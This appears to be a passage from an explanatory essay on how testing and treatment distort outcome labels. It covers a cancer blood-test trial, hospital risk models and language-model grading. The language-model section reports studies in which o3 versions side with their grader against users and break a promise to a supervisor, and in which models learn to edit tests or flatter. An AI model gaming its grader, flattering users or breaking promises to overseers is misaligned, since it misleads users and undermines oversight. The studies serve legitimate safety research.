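The investigators and GRAIL most emphasise the fall in stage 4 cancer, but they also cite a 25% fall in cancers diagnosed in an emergency. Lopes considers this second result the most encouraging, since cancers found in an emergency are rarely harmless. People's behaviour is unlikely to explain this fall, because those without a cancer signal did not know whether the laboratory had tested their blood.

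Critics reply that the trial failed by the standard its designers chose, and that neither stage nor emergency diagnosis is the same as death. Levin-Scherz quotes the accompanying *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial, in which the answer to whether the test is ready for population-wide screening is "an unambiguous 'no'". Anthony Letai, director of the US National Cancer Institute, calls such tests a "great ideal" but says the data don't support widespread use, according to The Cancer Letter's *Letai* (2026).

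False positives are a smaller part of the dispute than they are for many screening tests. Nearly 200,000 blood tests over three rounds produced 1,801 positive results. Doctors found cancer after 937 of these. The other 864 led to investigations that found none, but that is a low number of false positives for so many tests. The test also missed more than two-thirds of the cancers diagnosed within a year, so a negative result is weak reassurance.

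American regulators have had to act before anyone knows the test's effect on deaths. GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a panel advising the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 10–0 that Galleri was safe, 6–4 that it was effective and 7–2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. The panel also wanted GRAIL to remove claims of "early" detection. The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026) reports that the FDA said it would not consider clinical benefit in its decision. Approval on those terms would mean that the test finds cancer accurately enough, but would leave open whether people live longer because of it.

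The critics are right that these results don't justify screening a whole population. But the missed endpoint is weak evidence that the test fails to save lives, because a combined count of stage 3 and 4 cancers can't show any benefit from finding a cancer at stage 3 instead of stage 4.

### What later results could show

According to the NHS-Galleri trial's website, the researchers will repeat the stage analysis with an extra 12 months of data and look at cancer deaths "in a few years time".

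The extra year will test GRAIL's account of the stage 3 cancers. If the test merely found them early, the control group's combined count of stage 3 and 4 cancers should now overtake the tested group's. The comparison should stay cleaner than the one in MASAI as long as few people in the control group buy the test privately and the NHS does not introduce it.

A clear fall in deaths would settle the central question in the test's favour. If deaths fell but the combined late-stage count still showed no difference, that count would not have reflected a real benefit, and stage 4 alone would have been a better surrogate. If deaths stayed level while stage 4 cancers remained less common, the likely reason would be that, as in the earlier example, many patients moved to a better stage without a better outlook.

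The most likely result is a small difference in deaths that chance could explain. Levin-Scherz notes that the trial was too small to detect one, and even Etzioni's simulation, which assumed that the test worked, predicted a fall of less than 10%. People who expect a benefit and people who doubt it could both cite such a result.

Testing the control group's stored blood now could make the comparison of deaths more precise without needing more deaths. Nearly everyone tested during the trial got a negative result, and the test can hardly have changed what happened to them, so their deaths add noise to the comparison. Researchers could compare deaths among people who tested positive during the trial with deaths among control participants whose stored blood tests positive. Those control participants received no early treatment because of the test, so their records would come close to showing what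 happens when it detects a cancer and nobody acts on the result.

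## Hospital risk models: labels shaped by testing and treatment

Doctors usually know within weeks whether a pneumonia patient has survived, so developers of hospital models rarely have to wait decades for outcomes, as they would in prostate screening. But their labels still depend on what doctors did, because treatment changes the recorded outcome and not testing a patient can keep a diagnosis out of the record.

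### Why asthma looked protective

Hospital records contain only one of each patient's two potential outcomes: the outcome with treatment for treated patients, and the outcome without it for the others. A model trained on deaths in these records learns the risk under usual care, which mixes the two:

P(death | *x*, usual care) = *t* × P(death with treatment | *x*) + (1 − *t*) × P(death without treatment | *x*)

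Here *t* is the share of patients with features *x* whom doctors treat, and the formula assumes that treated and untreated patients with the same *x* are otherwise alike. When *t* is close to 1, the score is almost entirely the risk with treatment, but a doctor deciding whether someone needs the treatment has to know the risk without it.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One program, which learned simple if-then rules, learned a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

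Suppose a hospital gives all its asthma patients intensive care, and 5% of them die. Without that care, 25% would die. Among other patients, 11% die. A model trained on the hospital's records would estimate a 5% risk for asthma patients, lower than for the others. If the hospital then sent asthma patients home because of that estimate, their death rate would rise from 5% to 25%.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each risk factor a weight. The researchers rejected the networks because, although they could have corrected the asthma error, they could not see what similar errors the networks had learned.

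Caruana's team later analyzed the records of 14,199 of these patients using a model that adds up scores from a separate graph for each risk factor and for a few pairs of factors. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843, and a doctor could delete or redraw any graph that looked wrong. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the team suspects that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

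A readable model helps only if someone already knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If a model found an unfamiliar protective factor, doctors could not tell from its graph whether it was a medical discovery or the effect of good care. Test data would not help either, because the asthma patients in the test set also had intensive care. Deleting the asthma graph would therefore probably make the model look slightly less accurate. The same confounding by intervention made cured prostate cancers look harmless.

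### Predictions that change the outcome

Once doctors act on a model, its predictions affect the labels. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive six months and treats only the patients with the best outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy. These are the patients it was helping, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

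Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When everyone has radiotherapy, 70 of the patients with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast tumours survive six months. Without radiotherapy, survival would be the same for slow tumours, but only 20 of the patients with fast tumours would survive. The model correctly predicts 70% and 40% survival. If the hospital then stops treating patients with fast tumours because their predicted survival is lower, 20 more of them die within six months.

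The model now looks better. With only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of deaths that had the lower one. Before the change, these shares were 70 of 110 and 60 of 90, for an AUC of 0.65. Afterwards, they are 70 of 90 and 80 of 110, for an AUC of 0.75. The AUC rose because 20 more patients with the lower score died, as the model had predicted, after losing a useful treatment.

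The opposite can happen when a warning leads to useful action. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, so that staff can prevent it. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would return without extra care. Extra care for the high-risk group cuts its returns to 10. Both groups now return at the same rate, so the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.50, no better than guessing.

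| | Radiotherapy model | Readmission model |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes before use (of 200) | 90 deaths | 50 readmissions |
| Bad outcomes after use (of 200) | 110 deaths | 20 readmissions |
| AUC before use | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| AUC after use | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A hospital that monitored only AUC would keep the first model and withdraw the second. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a rise or fall in AUC can reveal whether a model does harm or good, but only if one also knows what doctors did before and whether the predicted event is good or bad. Their proof covers a simple case with two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In their simulations, harmful models could have a rising AUC even when treatment effects were not unusually strong.

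### What good calibration can hide

AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. A model is also well calibrated if its percentages are right, so that, for example, 40% of the patients given a 40% prediction have the outcome. The radiotherapy model is poorly calibrated after the hospital adopts it, because it still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours, but only 20% of them survive.

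The second result from van Amsterdam's team is that a model calibrated both before and after its adoption has not changed the outcome for anyone. For each kind of patient:

change in outcome rate = change in the share treated × effect of the treatment

For the fast tumours this is −1 × 20 percentage points, or 20 points lower survival. If a model is calibrated at both times, its unchanged prediction equals both the old rate and the new one, so the left side is zero. This means that either doctors treat these patients as they did before, or the treatment they changed has no effect on the outcome. The researchers conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

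That is too strong when a treatment has harms that the outcome leaves out. If the hospital had instead stopped radiotherapy for the patients with slow tumours, survival would have stayed at 70% and 40% and the model would have remained calibrated, but 100 people would have avoided side effects from a treatment that did not help them. Death records would also fail to show the benefit of a model that spared people surgery for harmless cancers. The proof also relies on each kind of patient having a separate score. In a real model, many kinds of patient share a score, and a gain for some could cancel out a loss for others.

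Retraining doesn't repair the radiotherapy model. After retraining on the new records, it would predict that 20% of patients with fast tumours survive, which is now true, so its calibration would be perfect again. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier work in which simply updating a model on outcomes it had influenced made it worse.

Such an error could last for years. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone whose chance of survival a model puts below 10%. Certain stem-cell transplant patients fall in that group. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital's records will not show the improvement, because none of these patients receive ECMO.

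### Patients who die after doctors withdraw life support

Doctors' predictions can be self-fulfilling even when no program is involved. Many people remain in a coma after resuscitation from cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery, they may withdraw life support, and the patient then dies whether or not the doctors were right.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, reviewed 1,431 such deaths at one centre. These included some deaths from organ failure or another cardiac arrest, where doctors might have held back treatment. For each patient, several experts independently estimated the chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. In 64% of cases, at least one expert put it at 1% or more, the threshold the researchers considered clinically important, but in 86% of cases every expert put it below 10%.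 The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have lowered their estimates, and nobody can check whether those estimates were right.

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this material to train models. Doctors had observed whether 1,068 of the patients recovered, but only the experts' estimates existed for another 1,429. The researchers trained one neural network on the first group alone. They trained another on both groups, also rewarding it for agreeing with the experts about the second group.

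| | Trained on observed outcomes | Trained to agree with experts too |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, observed outcomes | 0.882 | 0.884 |
| Brier score, observed outcomes (lower is better) | 0.116 | 0.407 |
| Average gap from experts' estimates, other patients | 41 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The two networks rank the first group equally well but give completely different predictions for the second, where families and doctors most need guidance. The first network's predictions are probably far too optimistic, because 68% of the patients it was trained on recovered. The second network has a Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, of 0.407, which is worse than the 0.25 a program would get by giving everyone a 50% chance. It scores this badly because it agrees with the experts partly by giving nearly everyone a low chance of recovery. A version with weaker expert influence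 fell in between on both measures. Shen and colleagues therefore argue that developers should report both and choose the trade-off openly.

One common approach is to leave out patients whose care was withdrawn and who might have recovered. Another is to count them all as patients who could not have recovered, which trains a model to predict when doctors will withdraw care. Withdrawing care can make a survivable coma look fatal, just as effective treatment made asthma look safe.

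### Learning only from tested patients

The other distortion arises before any treatment, because labels exist only for people whom someone decided to test. These selective labels affect training, and they also distort measured accuracy, which statisticians call verification bias. Suppose 100 people have a disease and a program flags 80 of them. Doctors give the definitive test to everyone the program flags and to one in ten of the others. They confirm the 80 and find two of the 20 people the program missed, so its sensitivity appears to be 98% (80 of 82) when it is really 80%.

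Selective testing can also lead a model to learn the wrong ranking. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied programs that detect acute coronary syndrome from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. It includes heart attacks and unstable angina, in which the heart muscle is short of blood but has not measurably died. Doctors confirm the syndrome by passing a tube into the arteries of the heart (catheterization), but only in patients they already suspect of having it.

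The researchers trained three models on emergency department patients who had cardiac catheterization, using as the label whether doctors reopened or bypassed a blocked artery within ten days. Among catheterized patients, the AUCs were between 0.740 and 0.770. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits without catheterization or a stress test. These patients lacked the original label, so the researchers counted deaths and other major heart events within 30 days. The AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to do better.

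Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to disease that does not show on an ECG. Doctors catheterize a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as severe pain or a blood test result. In an invented example, 1,000 people have normal ECGs and 1,000 have abnormal ones, and each group includes 50 people with disease that an ECG can't detect. The abnormal group also includes 200 people with disease that an ECG can detect. Doctors catheterize 90% of the abnormal group. In the normal group, they catheterize 90% of the people with hidden disease, because those people have symptoms, and 10% of the rest.

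| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 50 of 1,000 | 250 of 1,000 |
| Disease among tested people | 45 of 140 (32%) | 225 of 900 (25%) |
| Disease among untested people | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

A model trained on tested people learns that a normal ECG means higher risk, which is true for them. Among untested people, where a hospital would want to use the model to find missed cases, it ranks risk backwards. In the team's own simulation, with testing fully targeted in this way, the AUC among untested people fell below 0.5 once hidden cases made up about 35–40% of all cases.

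The models' performance depended heavily on the choice of label. The researchers trained separate models for different forms of the syndrome, using records from 18,909 patients in Chongqing who had all had their arteries examined. On the untested emergency patients, models trained on three types of heart attack had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.310, and one trained on a label that combined all the forms had an AUC of 0.517.

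Hidden cases may not explain the whole reversal. Heart attacks presumably counted as negatives in training the unstable-angina model, which would train it to give dangerous ECGs low scores. The untested group may also include people too frail for catheterization, many of whom would die. A model trained to predict who has an artery reopened could give these patients low scores. Neither explanation makes the models safe to use on untested patients, but both would matter to a developer trying to fix them.

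### Missed diagnoses

Besides counting harmless conditions, diagnosis labels can miss people who would benefit from a diagnosis. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) shows this using data from 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that tested everyone's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Many participants with abnormal results had no diagnosis or relevant treatment on record: 19% of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range, 32% of those with poor kidney function and 62% of those with haemoglobin low enough for anaemia.

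The researchers then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis should have a blood test. Some models learned from recorded diagnoses and others from the enrolment blood results, using the same inputs. Among the 10% of people each model scored highest, the models trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer people with diabetic-range results, 23% fewer with poor kidney function and 29% fewer with anaemia than the models trained on blood results. Finding one case of anaemia would have taken 15 tests instead of 11, compared with 33 if people were tested at random.

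A model trained on diagnoses partly learns who sees doctors and gets tested. Among non-white participants without a diabetes diagnosis, the model trained on diagnoses would have selected 26% for testing and found 32% of the undiagnosed cases. The model trained on blood results would have selected 74% and found 89% of the cases.

Doctors recorded 81% of the missing diabetes cases within five years, so waiting for later diagnoses helped, but they recorded only 31% of the missing anaemia cases. Of the anaemia models that Jeong's team compared, the one trained on diagnoses over the next five years was the best at predicting later diagnoses, so a developer who chose by that measure would have picked it, even though it was the worst at finding people who had been anaemic at enrolment.

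Testing everyone's blood removes the effect of doctors choosing whom to test, but an abnormal result may still be harmless. Among anaemic participants who were still undiagnosed when they were retested some years later, only 26% were still anaemic. Doctors may also have decided that a borderline result did not need a diagnosis. The gap between the models grew to 48% when the researchers counted only more severe anaemia, so mild cases can't explain all of it. Even so, the study can't show how many of the extra people would have benefited from being found.

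### Sepsis: counting harmless cases, and labels built from the inputs

Fedyukova, Pires and Capurro (2021), in *Quantifying machine learning-induced overdiagnosis in sepsis*, tried to measure overdiagnosis while a model was still in development. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Because it resolves within a hospital stay, the researchers hoped to avoid the long wait of a screening trial.

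Researchers trained a sepsis model on 39,216 intensive-care stays, where it reached an AUC of 0.86, and kept patients it had classified correctly, 680 with sepsis and 741 without. They sorted these patients into 24 groups with similar sequences of tests and treatments. In two of the groups, patients with sepsis were a minority and did not differ significantly from the others in death rate or organ function. The 29 sepsis patients in these two groups, 4.3% of the 680, were the possible cases of overdiagnosis.

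The figure does not estimate how many people had harmless sepsis, because these patients had antibiotics or other care that may have saved them. The patients without sepsis whom they resembled were also very sick. With so few people in a group, a real difference in deaths could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The researchers list the limited measures of treatment outcome as a weakness.

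Sepsis labels have another problem because most developers don't have an independent test for sepsis and instead apply a written definition to the patient's measurements. The usual definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection and an organ failure score of at least 2. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, point out that if the model's inputs include those measurements, the model can learn to reproduce the definition.

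They demonstrated this with the liver part of the organ-failure score, which depends entirely on the level of bilirubin in the blood. A neural network with bilirubin among its 43 inputs predicted the score with 97% accuracy. The network had learned little else about the liver, so when the researchers withheld bilirubin after training, it gave almost every patient a score of zero. Its accuracy fell to 76%, about the share of patients whose true score was zero.

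In their data, suspected infection alone reproduced the label for sepsis as a whole almost perfectly. Researchers usually define suspected infection by whether doctors have ordered antibiotics and blood cultures, so a model with that input would appear to detect sepsis when it had mostly detected that a doctor already suspected infection. Fedyukova's team reduced this risk by excluding patients with early suspected infection, although their inputs still included organ-failure scores.

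### Adjusting for treatment

One remedy is to estimate the risk without treatment from records in which some patients had it and others did not. The basic method compares treated and untreated patients with the same features. *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) lists the three assumptions that it needs:

- **Consistency:** the treatment is well defined, and a patient's recorded outcome is the one that this treatment produces. If "intensive care" covers very different kinds of care, the estimate has no clear meaning.
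- **Positivity:** patients of every kind have some chance of each option. If every asthma patient goes to intensive care, the data contain nothing about asthma patients who don't.
- **No unmeasured confounding:** once the model takes the recorded features into account, doctors' choices don't depend on anything else that affects the outcome. A doctor who notices that a patient looks grey, and doesn't write it down, violates this.

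Without such assumptions, researchers can learn very little from the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that they can then narrow the average outcome under an option only to a range as wide as the share of people who did not have that option. If 90% of asthma patients had intensive care and 20% of the others died, the death rate for all the patients without intensive care could be anywhere from 2% to 92%.

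A developer can narrow the range with outside knowledge of how well a treatment works. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) calculates the survival times that people who started statins, which lower cholesterol, would have had without the drugs. It then uses these times to test the model, so an error in the assumed effect of statins would carry over into the test.

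Shen and colleagues consider the assumptions hard to justify for comatose patients. Whether an outcome is observed depends on the same judgements about recovery that the model is supposed to inform, and on bedside factors that nobody recorded.

### Using outside knowledge about untested patients

*Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) proposes two ways to constrain estimates of disease among untested people. The first uses the known frequency of the disease. If 2% of a population has it, and doctors test 10% of people and find it in 8% of those, then about 1.3% of the rest must have it. The second assumes that some recorded feature affects testing only through the risk of disease. For example, doctors might be equally likely to test a tall woman and a short woman for cancer if both have the same risk.

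On simulated data, each constraint generally made the estimates more accurate. The researchers also used the method to estimate breast cancer risk in 54,746 women aged 45 or under, an age at which most women don't have mammograms. The estimates predicted later diagnoses, and using the known frequency of the disease made them more plausible.

For cancer, the first assumption is weaker than it sounds because official figures count diagnosed cancers. They rise when screening finds harmless cancers and miss those nobody has looked for. A model made to agree with these figures would reproduce both errors. The second assumption fails if doctors consider the chosen feature for reasons other than risk, as they might with income or family history.

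### Recording treatment and testing at random

Hospitals could make adjustment easier by recording when each treatment began, why the doctor chose it and whether the doctor had seen a model's prediction. Treatment times are useful even without the other details. For example, Jeong and colleagues cite a sepsis model that performed much worse when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment started. But adjustment works only if the record includes every factor that affected both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors treat everyone, even a complete record can't show what would have happened without treatment.

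Van Amsterdam's team suggests that hospitals that adopt a model track changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes, as well as the model's accuracy. To credit the model with any change, a hospital must assume that nothing else affected outcomes at the same time. The researchers therefore prefer a randomised trial in which only some clinicians can use the model.

To address selective testing, a hospital or research project could test a random sample of people. In the Biobank data, models trained on blood results from a random 10% of the training participants did at least as well as models that used the same results to correct recorded diagnoses. Random testing requires no assumptions about how doctors choose whom to test, provided the people who agree to be tested resemble those who don't. It is practical for a blood test, but a biopsy or heart catheterization is much harder to justify in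 people with no sign of disease.

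## Language models: training and judging where answers are late or missing

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, often can't wait for the outcome that matters either. If a chatbot advises someone on what to buy or which course to take, it may take months to become clear whether the advice was good, and the developer will probably never find out.

Much of the training therefore relies on quicker judgements. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or an automatic test. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's ratings, usually by training a second model to predict them.

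### How grading resembles diagnosis

| Cancer screening | Language-model training |
|---|---|
| A pathologist confirms cancer | The grader approves the answer |
| The person is better off for being found | The answer gives the user lasting help |
| A confirmed cancer would never have caused harm | An answer scores well without helping |
| A dangerous cancer has the label "no cancer" | The grader marks down a helpful answer |

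The two-term formula for cancer scores carries over, and training again rewards both terms equally:

P(approval | answer) = P(approval and lasting help | answer) + P(approval without lasting help | answer)

The analogy with overdiagnosis is inexact because a harmless cancer really is cancer by the pathologist's definition, while an answer can win approval by being false. A false answer is more like a misread biopsy, which a more careful examiner could catch. The closest equivalent of overdiagnosis is an accurate answer that does the user no good, such as a correct description of a product the user didn't need. Better fact-checking would not remove answers of this kind.

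### Rating advice before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when ratings come before the outcome. They trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, each customer had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and chose among three products. The chatbot could see a table of the products' prices and features, but the customer had to ask the chatbot about them.

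A larger language model simulated the customers. It selected what to buy and chose the better of two conversations, producing 11,000 comparisons for each task. In ordinary RLHF, it judged the conversations as soon as they ended. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it first received the simulated result of the purchase, for example that the screen was not 8K after all.

The researchers also calculated how well each customer had really done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid, for a maximum of 1.

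During training on immediate ratings, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose but their true score fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the chatbot trained this way said that two of the products had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

Liang's team then randomly assigned 200 people to one chatbot or the other.

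| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (wanted to return the purchase) | 64% | 23% |

The ratings collected just after the conversation don't show which chatbot was better, because chance could produce a gap of about 0.3 in either direction. A developer who collected only those ratings would have no reason to prefer the chatbot that gave much better advice. The two Danish breast-cancer models also looked equally good when each was scored on its own label.

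Liang and colleagues attribute the result to what each rating depends on. A customer who rates the conversation immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can make that prediction too optimistic. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so exaggerating no longer improves the rating. They argue that this holds even if the simulator is sometimes wrong.

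By that argument, the incentive to mislead customers about outcomes disappears, but a faulty simulator can still distort training. If it wrongly predicts that a certain brand will last for years, training will favour chatbots that steer customers towards that brand. The shopping task left little room for such errors, since the product table showed whether each item met the requirement. Simulating a small kidney tumour would require knowing how such tumours behave untreated, which is the missing information. Liang's team also acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough where consequences unfold over many stages.

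### When the model learns what its grader wants

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray note next to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model returned 4, following the grader over the user.

Such conflicts are usually hidden, because a model that aims to please its grader behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The team's full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes an experiment that distinguishes the two using two copies of the same model. The researchers trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained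 the other copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If each copy uses the style its own grader supposedly prefers more than the other copy does, the model is favouring the grader.

It matters that the documents name an opposing party. If they described only the grader's taste, a model might adopt that taste because users would probably want the same thing.

The team applied this method to four versions of o3 saved at different points in one training run, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts between other parties, so they had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

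In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could not finish its task without it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Grader supposedly rewards finishing | Grader supposedly rewards honesty | Gap |
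|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when, according to the documents, the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested only under those conditions would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the rise in siding with the grader was smaller and sometimes uncertain. Later versions might have absorbed the documents better, but Højmark and colleagues found that neither this nor several other explanations accounted for the change. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's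 favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

The comparison with cancer screening fails most clearly here, because a language model writes the answer that the grader examines, and training can reshape that answer to suit the grader. A program that reads scans can only pick out growths that already exist, and it can't make a harmless one look more like cancer under the microscope.

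In an invented example, a model gives candid answers 98% of the time and flattering ones the other 2%. The grader approves 60% of the candid answers and 90% of the flattering ones. Candid answers help the user half the time, and flattering ones never do. Each round of training multiplies each style's share by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

| Rounds of training | Flattering answers | Answers approved | Answers that help |
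|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 61% | 49% |
| 10 | 54% | 76% | 23% |
| 15 | 90% | 87% | 5% |

Checking the grader before training would barely have revealed the problem, because flattering answers were so rare then. The number of harmless cancers in the population limits overdiagnosis in screening, but there is no similar limit on how many flattering answers a model can write.

Language models also have an advantage over patients because researchers can run them again. Højmark's team gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs and observed both on the same task, which is like seeing both potential outcomes for one patient. Developers can also keep old answers and regrade them when they have a better grader. Pathologists can re-examine a stored tissue sample, but they can't observe how the tumour would have behaved if it had been left in place.

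Rerunning a model can't show how a person who took its advice and bought the wrong television would have fared with the right one. To measure the effect on people, Liang's team had to compare randomly assigned groups, as a screening trial does.

### When the experts' answers are wrong

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from researchers in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The team turned the answers into numbers that would be hard to guess, so that a program could grade them. They then tested AI agents, which are language models that can run code and use tools such as web search. The best agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of $2.33.

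Astra's score was lower at first because several of its answers did not match the experts' solutions. When the team asked the experts to check again, the experts found subtle errors in their own work, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Judging a program by its agreement with experts can therefore mark correct answers as wrong, as would have happened here without the second check.

Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can bias a model's score, because corrections can raise it but never lower it. This resembles verification bias in medical testing. The risk is smaller here because two people or programs working separately are unlikely to reach the same hard-to-guess number through different mistakes. But some of the experts used AI tools when preparing their solutions, so their errors and the agents' may not always have been independent.

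The experts could settle these disagreements by redoing the calculations, because the answers don't depend on future events. Rereading a scan can't settle whether a tumour is harmless, since that depends on what happens later.

Some fields provide a reliable check almost at once. In a computer-checked proof, a simple program verifies that each step follows from the ones before. The checker need not be as capable as whoever found the proof, so people can trust a proof that none of them could have produced. Chandra and colleagues cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AI agents found the solution, and OpenAI released it with a formal proof.

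*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how automatic checking has allowed rapid progress in mathematics and programming. It contrasts these fields with creative writing, open-ended questions and complex tasks, where the quality of an answer may depend on people's preferences or on long-term consequences. Learned graders can score such work, but their scores remain proxies for its quality.

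Software tests are a weaker check than a proof checker. They cover only the cases that someone wrote down, and Redwood's models learned to change the tests. Even a sound proof shows only that a theorem is true, and people may learn much later whether the theorem is useful. Chandra's team reports, from experience rather than measurement, that current agents asked to propose new physics problems tend to dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting.

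### Looking for contradictions

We may be able to show that a model has made a mistake even when nobody knows the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose asking the model related questions whose answers must be consistent. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so at least one forecast is wrong, whatever happens.

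In general, a check needs questions related in a way that guarantees a relation between their true answers. If the model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong, but the check does not show which.

Fluri's team tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. If a position has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, turning or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's evaluations of each position and its turned or mirrored versions, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 0.09% of the positions, or about 180, the evaluations differed by more than 0.5. An amateur could recognise these as mistakes without knowing the correct evaluation.

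The method also works where selective labels hide the outcome. A court can't learn whether a suspect it kept in jail would have committed another crime if released. The researchers asked an older language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, then to decide again with altered criminal records. In 78 cases, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

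Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. A cancer program could give a scan the same score however it was turned, and never put a patient's ten-year risk below the five-year risk, yet still treat every harmless tumour as dangerous. Fluri and colleagues found that fixing one kind of inconsistency need not fix another. Instructing GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite reduced serious contradictions between the two from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but serious disagreements between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The method also assumes that a forecast does not affect the outcome, so it does not cover self-fulfilling predictions like those in hospitals.

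In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how many errors a consistency check would miss. They gave two language models questions from financial exams and a set of financial calculations, then changed the questions in ten ways, such as rewording them, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) were highly consistent across the variants. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

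Consistency was more useful than the 60% figure suggests. About 90% of all answers were highly consistent, so errors were underrepresented among the highly consistent ones.

| | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly consistent | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Less consistent | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 23,170 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Keeping only the consistent answers would cut the error rate by a third. But asking the same model again would remove few of the remaining errors, since it repeated most of them.

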